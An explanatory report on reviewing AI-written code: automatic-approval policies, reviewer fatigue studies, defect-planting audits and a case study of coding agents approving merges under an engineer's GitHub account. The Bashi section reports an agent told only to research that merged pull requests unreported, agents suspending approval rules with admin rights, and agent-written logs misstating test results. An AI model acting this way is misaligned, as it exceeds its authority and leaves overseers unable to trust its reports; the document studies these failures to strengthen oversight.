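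Agents earn trust separately for each type of task. Meta gives its main coding agent a separate set of instructions for each job, such as removing unused code. A job qualifies for merging without a person's approval only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days and people have rarely reverted or rejected them. For trusted jobs, changes ranked in the safer half of all changes can merge this way, while less established jobs are limited to the safest fifth. For changes written by people, the default is the safest 5%.

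A good risk score should produce this low incident rate no matter who reviews the changes. Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would then cause 40% of incidents, so each would be about a thirteenth as likely to cause an incident as a flagged change. RADAR also excludes sensitive code, so its changes would have caused fewer incidents even if people had reviewed them all. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison isn't causal.

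When Meta doubled the range of risk scores it would accept, from the safest quarter to the safest half, it saw no rise in reverts or incidents. This is good evidence that Meta can identify a large group of changes that seldom cause incidents. A smaller company without Meta's incident records and gradual releases might not get the same result.

### Intercom's tenfold gap

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases, and that AI approves 19% with no human reviewer. The company's revert rates seem to suggest that AI writes safer code than people do. It reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones, and 0.22% of AI-written frontend changes, compared with 2.00% of human-written ones.

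These rates don't compare people and agents doing the same work. If agents drive 93% of changes, people write at most 7%, and those are probably unusual. They may include urgent repairs during an outage, or work that an agent has already tried and failed to do. Suppose that engineers revert 0.4% of routine changes and 6% of hard ones, whoever wrote them:

| Author | Routine changes | Hard changes | Reverts per 1,000 changes |
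|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 980 | 20 | 5 |
| People | 100 | 900 | 54 |

The mix of tasks alone would then produce Intercom's tenfold gap. But the mix would have to be extreme, and the gap may come from a combination of easier tasks, smaller changes and better code.

The size of changes could contribute, because Intercom's reviewer refuses to approve large ones, which encourages engineers to have agents write small ones. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared pull requests in open-source projects and found that agents' were smaller than people's and more often consisted of documentation or tests. But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that changes labelled as AI-written were larger than the others at an anonymised software company.

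He and colleagues also show how the counting method can mislead. At that company, AI-labelled changes were 5.9 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but a revert here means a pull request that undoes earlier work. If an engineer undoes an agent's faulty change by hand, the revert counts as human-written. Safer changes may also be more likely to carry the AI label. As the share of AI-labelled changes rose from almost nothing to about 90%, the share of reverts across the company fell only slightly. It should have fallen sharply if AI authorship had made reverts ten times rarer.

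Intercom could run the same check. With agents writing 93% of changes, its backend figures imply an overall revert rate of about 0.9%. If the rate was above 5% when people wrote everything, agents have probably lowered it, but if it was already near 1%, people are still writing the hard changes.

Other comparisons don't show a consistent advantage for AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found fewer reverts for Claude Code than for people, but 34% more for another agent, OpenHands. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same projects and found that 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's, with an odds ratio of 1.62. Those agents are now more than a year old, but the study counted repairs, which revert rates leave out.

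Intercom's evidence for automatic approval itself is weaker. In its pilot, AI approved just over 100 changes and engineers reverted none. Even if the true revert rate were 1%, 100 changes would include no reverts 37% of the time. Intercom also points out that people had approved every past product change that caused an outage, but this was bound to be true because people used to approve all changes.

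### Where companies draw the line

| Company | Approved without a person | Examples of what still goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Customer.io | Over 60% of changes | Architecture and infrastructure |
| Meta | 60% of eligible changes | Financial-reporting code |
| Assembled | 43% of merged changes | Login, billing and permissions |
| Rewind | About 40% of changes | Login, secrets and encryption |
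| PostHog | 20% of changes | Changes containing listed words |
| Intercom | 19% of changes | Large changes |
| Airwallex | None | Everything |

A higher share doesn't necessarily mean a company takes more risk. Rewind's is high partly because many of its changes are one-line version updates to an internal library, which the company has already tested elsewhere. Airwallex, a payments company, requires human review of every change, with no exception for agents, according to Built In's *How These Tech Teams Ship Faster Without Compromising Quality*.

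Vercel's rules for human approval differ by product. Its AI SDK is a package of code that developers download more than 20 million times a week and build into their own applications. Grammel and Dodds (2026) explain in *Building a software factory for AI SDK* that agents write a quarter to a third of its merged changes, but a person reviews and merges every one. Vercel can roll back its own website in minutes, but it can't roll back a package already running inside other companies' products.

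### How to start

A company should begin by measuring how often it reverts or repairs the kinds of change it expects to call low-risk. Ona spent two weeks looking for changes that human reviewers had approved without adding anything. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but reviewers may also approve a change without comment because they haven't read the code. One reader of PostHog's newsletter asked whether its AI was doing more than imitating reviewers who approve changes without scrutiny.

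The AI can then label every change silently while people review as usual. Rewind did this for a week and required 90% agreement with its human reviewers before going live. Agreement is an easy test to pass. At Vercel, reviewers asked for corrections to only 0.9% of low-risk changes, so a program that approved all of them without checking them would have agreed with the reviewers about 99% of the time. A harder test is to run the AI on the changes that caused past incidents, and on a few hundred changes that engineers have graded without seeing its labels.

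Engineers should see the labels and the reasons for them, and be able to object easily. The company can add each confirmed mistake to the classifier's tests. Some engineers will object that the policy is too strict. Wang says Assembled's first policy rejected so many harmless changes that engineers would probably have stopped using it.

Automatic approval should start with one codebase and one or two kinds of change. Assembled started with changes that affected only tests, which was safe but covered only a handful of changes a week. A daily limit and a delay before merging, both used at Meta, reduce the damage if the classifier is wrong.

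From the first day, people should carefully audit a random sample of the changes that AI approves, preferably before release. The auditor shouldn't know what the AI concluded. If AI approves 200 changes a week and people audit one in ten, they will audit 300 in 15 weeks. If they find no serious faults, the share of AI-approved changes with such faults is probably below 1%. An audit can also find faults that would never lead to a revert, if the auditor has time to look for them.

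A company should base its stopping rules only on its record of low-risk changes. Vercel based its 5.1% limit on all the changes in the codebase. Even if applied only to the 671 unreviewed changes, that limit would have allowed 34 reverts. Suppose a company normally reverts 0.4% of its low-risk changes and approves 800 automatically in four weeks. It would expect about three reverts and could stop automatic approval at eight. It would reach eight less than 2% of the time if quality hadn't changed, and about three quarters of the time if the revert rate had tripled.

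A single security hole or loss of data should also pause automatic approval until engineers know why the change got through. Switching to a new AI model should pause it too. Ona treats replacing its model as a change to the policy, because its evidence applies only to the old model. Until the new model has passed the same tests, it should label changes, but its labels should not be used to approve them.

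## Keeping human review from becoming a rubber stamp

Risk tiers determine which changes go to a person, but they don't ensure that the person reads the code. At Vercel, people used to approve about half of all changes without writing a comment. Some of those changes probably needed no comment, but an approval without one looks the same in the records whether the reviewer read the code carefully or not at all.

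### Why people stop inspecting

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI models wrote code. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the rare jumps of twice the usual distance. After the first half hour they missed more of them. Later researchers described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. In a 1996 experiment, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

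Code reviewers, like Mackworth's volunteers, are looking for something rare. If engineers later revert 1.1% of changes, a reviewer reads about 90 changes for each one that goes wrong. At 48 changes a day, that is about one bad change every two days. Better coding agents and AI reviewers that catch the easy faults first make bad changes rarer still.

Some skimming is a sensible choice. At ten minutes a change, finding that one bad change takes 15 hours of reading, even for a reviewer who never misses anything. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that how carefully they checked AI output depended on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the AI. But some realised only later that their checking had slipped. Others kept prompting the AI and approving its actions while paying attention only to whether the final result worked.

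Polished code makes careful reading seem less necessary. Untidy code used to be a sign that the author had been careless, but agents write tidy code even when it is wrong. The shop's faulty order page is four neat lines, and the login check at the top makes it look as though someone had thought about security. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, analyses articles and Reddit threads about code review. Many developers in these sources argued that polish makes reviewers less vigilant. Others complained that nobody can explain why an agent designed the code as it did. The study treats these opinions as hypotheses to test.

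Attackers can exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core weakness of systems that ask people to confirm each action. It also cites Google DeepMind, which anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue. For example, an attacker who controlled a coding agent could wear reviewers down with a hundred harmless changes before submitting a harmful one.

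### Long queues and short reviews

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports that half said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. These figures are based on respondents' impressions rather than measurements. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from the finding that people can't keep up.

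A nearly full queue gives reviewers a strong reason to hurry. Suppose one reviewer has an eight-hour day, changes arrive at random, and reviews vary in length. A standard queueing formula gives the average time a change waits before the reviewer starts on it:

| Changes arriving a day | Wait if reviews average 10 minutes | Wait if reviews average 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
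| 42 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 45 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 47 | 7 hours 50 minutes | 29 minutes |

A reviewer who handles 45 changes a day cuts the average wait from two and a half hours to 24 minutes by spending two minutes less on each change. Colleagues notice the shorter wait immediately, but they may not notice the faults the reviewer missed until months later.

At Salesforce, which makes business software, code volume rose by about 30%, and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that changes waited longer each quarter, while the time people spent reviewing the largest ones levelled off or fell. The company concluded that reviewers were no longer meaningfully engaging with those changes. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports hearing similar stories. Some developers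 approve a change whenever the AI reviewer has no real comments, and those who still read carefully are overloaded.

Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers in open-source AI projects are commenting less on each line of code. By June 2026, people were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024. On changes with no detected AI use, the figure was 46%. Over the same period, the number of lines produced by the median regular contributor nearly tripled, rising 183%. Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers were writing at least as many comments per contributor as before, though this estimate is rough because it combines a median with pooled averages. If so, comments per line fell because reviewers had far more code to read, not because they were making less effort.

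### Experiments on reviewing AI-written code

Labelling code as AI-written makes people look at it for longer. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code couldn't explain the result.

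Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled passages, with the largest increase on complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between fixations didn't change, which the researchers take to mean that participants read no more thoroughly. That interpretation may be too pessimistic, because the paper cites an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more of the faults. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but didn't measure how many the participants found.

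An AI reviewer's comments can also direct a person's attention to the wrong things. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems, but they didn't find a greater number of serious ones or save any time. A company might do better if its reviewers read a change before seeing the AI's comments.

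These experiments don't show whether professionals find fewer faults in agents' code after months of reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue in reviewers of AI-written changes as subjects for future research. For now, the best evidence on long-term effects comes from the records of open-source projects.

### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

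*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. They also sorted the reviews into ten equal groups by how many reviews the person had already done.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
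| Approvals, first and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approvals, first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requests for changes, first and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median time from opening to review, first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. Yu and colleagues conclude that reviewers probably got used to agents' code and began approving it by reflex as their workload grew. Yu and colleagues also think the delay grew because code waited longer in the queue, not because reviewers read more slowly.

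They tested several other explanations. The size of agents' pull requests barely changed, so it doesn't explain the rise in approvals. In a statistical model that included both the date and each reviewer's experience, experience accounted for the rise. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% of reviews in January to 29.1% in June. People who reviewed code from several agents mostly became more approving of each, which would be surprising if only one agent had improved.

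But all of the main agents received updates during those months, so approvals may have risen because the code got better. The statistical model can't completely rule this out, because reviewers gained experience over the same months. The median reviewer did only 17 reviews, too few to reliably separate the effect of experience from the effect of time.

Reviewers may also have become better at using agents. The person who reviews an agent's change often assigned the task too, and with practice people write clearer instructions and learn which jobs to keep for themselves. Approvals would then rise with experience, but only for agents' changes. If people kept the harder jobs, that could also explain why approvals of human-written changes fell.

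The approval figures are also easy to misread because they are shares of reviews, and one pull request can have several reviews. If a reviewer comments twice before approving a change, the approval rate for that change is one in three. If the agent's next change needs only one round of comments, its rate is one in two, although the reviewer approved both changes in the end.

The fall in comments adds less evidence than it seems to, because much of it may result from the rise in approvals. Reviews that didn't approve the change fell from 72.1% of the total to 57.6%. If approving reviews contained no comments on specific lines and other reviews contained the same number throughout, that shift alone would cut comments per review by 20%, compared with the actual fall of 22%. Some approving reviews do contain comments, so the true effect is smaller.

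*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later study of the same 400 reviewers, examined 10,104 of their comments and found no steady decline in variety of vocabulary, technical detail or how often comments asked for something specific. Average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Each reviewer's comments did become less like their earlier ones, but the changes differed from reviewer to reviewer. Approval rates tended to change before technical detail did, so a company that waited for comments to get vaguer would notice the problem too late.

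It seems clear that these reviewers approved agents' changes more readily as they gained experience. To find out whether they also missed more bugs, researchers would have to trace bugs found later back to the changes each reviewer approved.

### More changes reviewed, but by whom

Agarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, who also analyzed developers' opinions, found what looks like the opposite trend in the pull requests of 2,860 open-source projects. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written changes had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady 14% for human-written changes.

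The two trends are compatible, because Yu and colleagues measured the outcomes of reviews, while Agarwal and colleagues measured whether a review took place. A project that starts requiring review of every agent's change will get more reviews, and some may be careless. The studies also cover different periods, and Yu's data end in July 2025, when merging agents' work without review was still common.

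Other evidence on reviewers' effort is mixed. In the Carnegie Mellon data, half of agents' changes received no review comments, compared with 38% of people's. But *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, finds that people went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean reviewers were more careful, or the code needed more correction.

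Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on how researchers count the person who launched the agent. Agarwal and colleagues give these average shares of each project's merged changes:

| People who took part in the review | Agents' changes | People's changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who launched the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
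| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The top row is higher than the February figures because it covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones.

The measured rate of independent review for agents' changes depends on whether the agent counts as a tool or as the author. If it's a tool, the person who launched it is the author and can't independently review the change. Counted this way, 25.4% of agents' changes had an independent review, about half the 48.0% for people's changes. If the agent is the author, the person who launched it can count as an independent reviewer, and the share rises to 65.5%, about a third higher than for people's changes.

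The engineer who launched the agent can act as a second reader when checking for a missing permission check, because they didn't write the code. But they are poorly placed to catch the free-shipping mistake, because if they believe the rule is "orders over £50 ship free", they will see that the agent's function does exactly what they asked. A company should therefore count that engineer as the author when it decides whether a risky change has had an independent review.

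### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Small changes** have the most research support. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies that predate coding agents, which show that the size and spread of a change affect the reviewer's workload and how many defects reviewers find. Salesforce's experience with its largest pull requests is consistent with those findings. An agent can split its work with little effort, as long as the reviewer can still see the whole task.

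Some evidence supports **limits on reviewers' load**. After Vercel stopped requiring people to review low-risk changes, reviewers raised security concerns in a much larger share of high-risk reviews. The high-risk label may have caused part of that rise by prompting reviewers to think about security. A limit works only if changes above it wait or qualify for automatic approval, because reviewers will read faster if the company still expects everything to merge by Friday.

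**Rotation** is so far only a proposal. Yu and colleagues recommend it, as does *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which suggests moving people between tasks, or between working with and without AI. Neither presents a trial of rotation in code review. Reviewers moved to unfamiliar code would be less likely to catch something like the gift-card bug, so it would be better to rotate people between reviewing and other work on the same part of the program.

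Yu and colleagues also suggest a second check on anyone who approves many changes in a row, but a long streak is weak evidence of carelessness. If 95% of changes deserve approval, even a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving any given 20 in a row.

**A stated intent** lets the reviewer check the code against what it was meant to do. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt printed in the AI label. Some looked back and forth between prompt and code to see whether they matched, and others read the prompt first to understand what the code was for. This shows that reviewers want the information, but not that it helps them find faults.

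Whoever asked for the change should state its purpose. Salesforce built a tool that infers a developer's purpose from the code and related records, then groups the changed files accordingly. That could make a huge diff easier to follow. But if the agent misread the request, a tool that relied on the code alone would repeat the mistake.

**Running the code** probably helps, though reviewers can rely too much on tests someone else has run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, reports that some treat test results as a guarantee that the code is correct. A reviewer learns more by trying something the tests don't cover, such as logging in as one customer and requesting another's order.

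A concrete failure seems to help people repair code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), researchers put small bugs into otherwise correct AI-written programs used by 917 students. Students were more likely to edit the code directly, and to succeed on their next attempt, when a failure came from a planted bug than when it came from a poor prompt. The students knew to expect mistakes and could see which test had failed, so the study doesn't show how many bugs they would have noticed on their own.

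### Planting defects to test reviewers

Most ways of monitoring reviewers measure activity. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise for more complex work. Those figures are easy to collect, but review time can include time when nobody is reading, such as when an engineer leaves a diff open during lunch. The interviews in *Looks Fine to Me* revealed no single behaviour that reliably distinguished good oversight from bad.

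In a planted-defect audit, the company adds known faults to some of the changes that people review and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted defects, or 60%. With so few defects, luck has a large effect on the result. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate the range of plausible catch rates, is

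(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught (0.6), n is the number planted (20), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The middle of the range is 58.4% and it extends 19.7 points either way, so the reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. More defects narrow the range:

| Planted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
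| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |

An audit of 20 planted defects can still be useful. If reviewers catch 12, that is good evidence against a manager's belief that they catch 90%. If they catch only two, the top of the range is about 30%, which is still worrying. But 20 defects are too few to track a trend. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40%, the company would need about 100 defects in each period. If people review 200 changes a week and the company plants two defects among them, it would take about a year to reach 100.

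The formula also assumes that each result is independent. If five reviewers each get four of the 20 defects, a careful reviewer may catch all four and a tired one none. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between results from the same person, the 20 defects provide about as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 32% to 83%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes this problem in a test of AI reviewers. The researchers ran each of eight cases three times, so they couldn't treat the 24 runs as independent results. A company should therefore spread different defects across many reviewers.

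The audit also needs unaltered changes, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar audit of an AI checker, using 12 defective programs and 12 sound ones. The checker caught 10 of the 12 defects (a 95% interval of 55% to 95%) and accepted all 12 sound programs. A human expert checked each pair before the audit, which took about five minutes per pair, so checking 100 pairs would take about a day.

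The planted faults should resemble those behind the company's past incidents, including missing permission checks and misread business rules. Obvious faults would make reviewers look better than they are. The company should tell reviewers in advance that it runs audits, and should not use the results to punish individuals. It also needs to automatically block any planted fault from being merged, even after someone approves it, and show the reviewer the answer straight away.

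Planting defects may also make reviewers more attentive, because they see defects more often. If one change in 90 has a real defect and the company plants one in another, reviewers see twice as many. Telling reviewers about the audits may also make them feel more accountable, and accountability reduced automation bias in the 1996 experiment. But reviewers who know about the audits may read more carefully than usual, so the catch rate may fall if the company stops planting defects.

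### When nobody understands the code

Even if AI reviewers caught every defect, a company that stopped reading its code would lose knowledge. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* finds that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments concern defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also ask questions to understand a change, discuss how to test it and pass on what they know.

In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, but only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% were mostly checking that the code ran and passed its tests. So reviewers may not understand much of what they approve, even at companies that require human review.

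Using AI can also make it harder to learn the skills that review requires. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and debugging, and they were not significantly faster on average. These developers were learning something new, so an expert who delegates familiar work may lose less. But a company that gives all its routine code to agents removes the tasks that junior engineers used to learn from.

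Some people at AI companies say they lose track of their own work. One Anthropic employee, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, said that on some days "everything breaks and I don't understand why". An agent can usually explain the code, but an engineer who hasn't read it will struggle to tell whether the explanation is right.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for the leading AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain how it works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. The meeting might last 90 minutes. Participants could use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions. They could divide the subject between them, as long as somebody understood each important part. A failed audit would pause any release that depended on the work until they had filled the gap in their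 understanding, but it wouldn't count against anyone's performance review.

A few audits can detect widespread ignorance. If a team can't explain a quarter of its work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If the team can't explain 5% of its work, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. Nobody has yet tested the method at an AI company, and auditors would need enough expertise to recognise a bad answer.

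An ordinary company could try a check that takes much less work. Once a quarter, the online shop could ask the checkout page's code owners to explain, without an agent's help, what happens when a customer pays with both a discount code and an old gift card. If none of them can, someone should read that code before the team approves another change to it.

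## Recording who approved a change and who answers for it

When someone approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the version of the code and the time. Companies and auditors treat that record as evidence that a second person examined the change. This assumes that only people use people's accounts, but at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software, coding agents used them too.

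*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the 786 pull requests that Bashi merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji leads the company's three-person engineering team and ran many Claude Code sessions at once, mostly through one GitHub account. Agents had a part in about 84% of the pull requests. From 3 October, branch protection required passing tests and an approval from an account other than the author's before any merge into the main branch. Excluding automatic dependency updates, 263 pull requests were merged after that date, and all of them met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

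In 57 of those 71 cases, the pull request also carried a marker showing that an engineer's agent had worked on the code. One agent wrote the change and another approved it, but GitHub's record looks the same as if one engineer had written the code and another had read it.

### Checking every merge

Branch protection works only where a company has switched it on. Manji therefore worked out from GitHub's records whether each merge had met the two conditions:

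1. Identify the last version of the pull request before the merge.
2. Look for an approval of exactly that version, given before the merge by an account other than the author's. An approval doesn't count if GitHub cancelled it or the reviewer replaced it with a later verdict.
3. Find the latest run of the required tests on that version that started before the merge. It must have passed, and finished before the merge.
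4. Pass the merge only if it has both the approval and the test run.

The exact version approved matters because agents often keep editing after approval. If a colleague approves the online shop's discount-code fix and the agent then adds another line, the colleague has not seen all the code that is about to merge. GitHub can cancel an approval when the code changes. At Bashi, it cancelled 106 approvals between 28 September and 16 October, on a quarter of the pull requests.

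| Period in 2026 | Merges | Merges that passed the check |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| From 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| From 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

Most of the early failures lacked an approval. The tests had passed before the merge in 379 of the first 391 cases.

The six failures after 3 October were on working branches, which the company had deliberately left unprotected. Agents had built one large change as a chain of eight pull requests, and on 14 October an agent merged seven of them down the chain in 58 seconds. Each merge altered the next pull request, so six of an engineer's approvals no longer matched the code, and the tests on the new versions hadn't started. Before the combined change entered the main branch, it got a new approval and passed its tests, as the company's rule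 required. GitHub still lists the technical lead as the person who merged all seven pull requests, although an agent did it.

Bashi's own change log also contained errors. On 1 October, while branch protection was off for emergency work, a merge script recorded four changes as having passed their tests when they hadn't. The script had read a summary of each pull request's checks instead of the result of the required test on the final version. Three changes had failed that test, and it hadn't started for the fourth. The test depended on the date and was failing on the main branch too, so the changes may have been sound. But agents had helped write the log, and an auditor who relied on it would have believed all four had passed. The script now looks up the specific test run.

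### What no record could show

Manji also had transcripts of the agents' sessions, which show whether an agent submitted a given approval. Between 28 September and 16 October, the technical lead's account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent submitted each of those approvals.

Neither the transcripts nor GitHub's records show who decided to approve each change. Sometimes Manji decided and an agent passed the decision on, and sometimes Manji left the decision to an agent that had reviewed the code. Nobody recorded which approvals were which, so the study can't establish whether a person considered any particular one of the 71 changes.

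An engineer's account approved the other 192 merges, but agents had a part in some of those approvals too. One of the two engineers told Manji that review agents "read the diff, run the tests and checks, and draft the review". The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides whether to post the draft. When asked whether they had read and understood every changed line of agents' pull requests, this engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

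Both engineers said a review was useful when they tested the change against something outside the diff. One had run a new test five times and seen it fail three times, although it had passed in CI. The other tried boundary values, the equivalent of an order for exactly £50. They said reviews added little when they only confirmed what CI had already shown, or when an engineer read only the diff, "like a model would". These are only two people's answers, given to their manager.

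One engineer also approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix an invalid figure that would have looked valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes and approve only once the author has met it.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

On 19 August, an agent that was supposed only to research and report back merged two pull requests and submitted a new one to replace a third. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

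After mistakes like this, the team wrote corrections into files for later sessions to read. Manji classified 45 of these corrections with an AI model's help. Three were enforced by a technical mechanism, seven were partly enforced by one, and 35 existed only as written instructions, which took effect only if an agent received the file and followed it. The agents' account also had administrator rights, so the agents could suspend the approval rules, and they sometimes did before 3 October.

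Manji recommends giving agents their own identities, so that an agent's actions never appear under a person's name. On GitHub, the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit reviews, so the company has to control which approvals count as well. It can do this by listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval for every merge. Agents can still comment on changes and merge the ones that people have approved. Only people should be able to change the protection settings, and the company should log every such change.

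The company should also log who accepted each change, which version they accepted and on what basis. An entry proves very little if an agent can write it. The simplest reliable entry is an approval from an account that no agent can use, with a short explanation. For the shop's shipping rule, the explanation might read, "Placed a £48 order on the test site and was charged for shipping. Did not read the tests." Anyone reading that later would know that the engineer had not checked every line.

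Reserving approval for people takes up their time, even at a small company. The 71 approvals came in two weeks, or about five a day. At ten minutes each, Manji could have reviewed them in under an hour a day. But the study's example of a pull request near the median size changed 922 lines. At half an hour each, the 71 reviews would have taken more than 35 hours, nearly half of one person's working time. Writing "left to the agent" in the log takes seconds, and would at least let the company count the risky changes that no person had decided on.

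Bashi hasn't tested most of these remedies. Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using the technical lead's account, but Manji planned to give them their own identity before the company's audit. The study covers one company, and Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record and wrote the paper with Claude's help. But other companies could check their own merges the same way, and checking Bashi's 786 took only about a thousand requests to GitHub.

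### GitHub's AI reviewer can now approve

Since 1 September 2026, a company can also let an AI reviewer approve changes openly. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (GitHub, 2026) announces that an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can count towards the number required for a merge. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can allow it for a whole organisation or for single repositories, and can limit it to certain file paths. If someone pushes new code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

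Even with the feature off, every Copilot review includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve. The opinion doesn't count towards the merge, but it could encourage a tired reviewer to click "approve" without reading further.

An approval under Copilot's name shows who approved a change more accurately than one that an agent submits under an engineer's name. But if a company requires one approval before merging and meant it to come from a person, turning on Copilot approvals can accidentally let through changes that no person has approved. Before turning the feature on, the company should decide which files need a person's approval and make people the code owners of those files.

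GitHub is stricter about changes that its own coding agent writes. Manji notes that approval from the person who asked for the change doesn't count towards the required reviews, so someone else has to approve it.

### What auditors ask

Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. Under criterion CC8.1, the company should authorise, test, approve and implement software changes in a controlled way, but a second person doesn't have to review each one. Bashi chose to require that review as evidence that it met the criterion.

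Manji lists the questions an auditor is likely to ask, and what GitHub's records leave out:

| Auditor's question | What the records can't show | What to record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | Whether a person or an agent decided | Separate identities for agents, and the decision behind each approval |
| Did the approved version merge? | How closely anyone reviewed a change combined from several others | Approval of the final combined version |
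| Did the tests pass first? | What the required tests contained at the time | The list of tests in force, and the exact run |
| Did anything bypass the process? | Past protection settings | Every change to the settings, with its time and reason |
| Who merged it? | Whether a person or an agent did, and on whose instruction | The session that merged it, and its instructions |

An auditor compares what a company did with the process it described. If the shop's description says that a second engineer approves every change, an agent's approval under an engineer's name would break the shop's own rule, even though CC8.1 might have allowed a process without a second engineer. Manji expects an auditor to look at changes that reached production and to read each approval as the technical lead's. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production. Bashi intends to disclose the agents' role,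 but no auditor has yet assessed its evidence.

Vercel, which lets an agent approve low-risk changes, argues that compliance frameworks require a well-defined process for managing changes, "not specifically manual peer review". Its head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the system. Phamous and colleagues report that 52% of approvals had no documentation under mandatory human review, whereas every change now has a written risk assessment. Auditors therefore have more to examine, but a model can write a convincing justification for the wrong risk label. The company's weekly figures on reverts, rollbacks and the classifier's accuracy are better evidence of control, because they could show that the process was failing.

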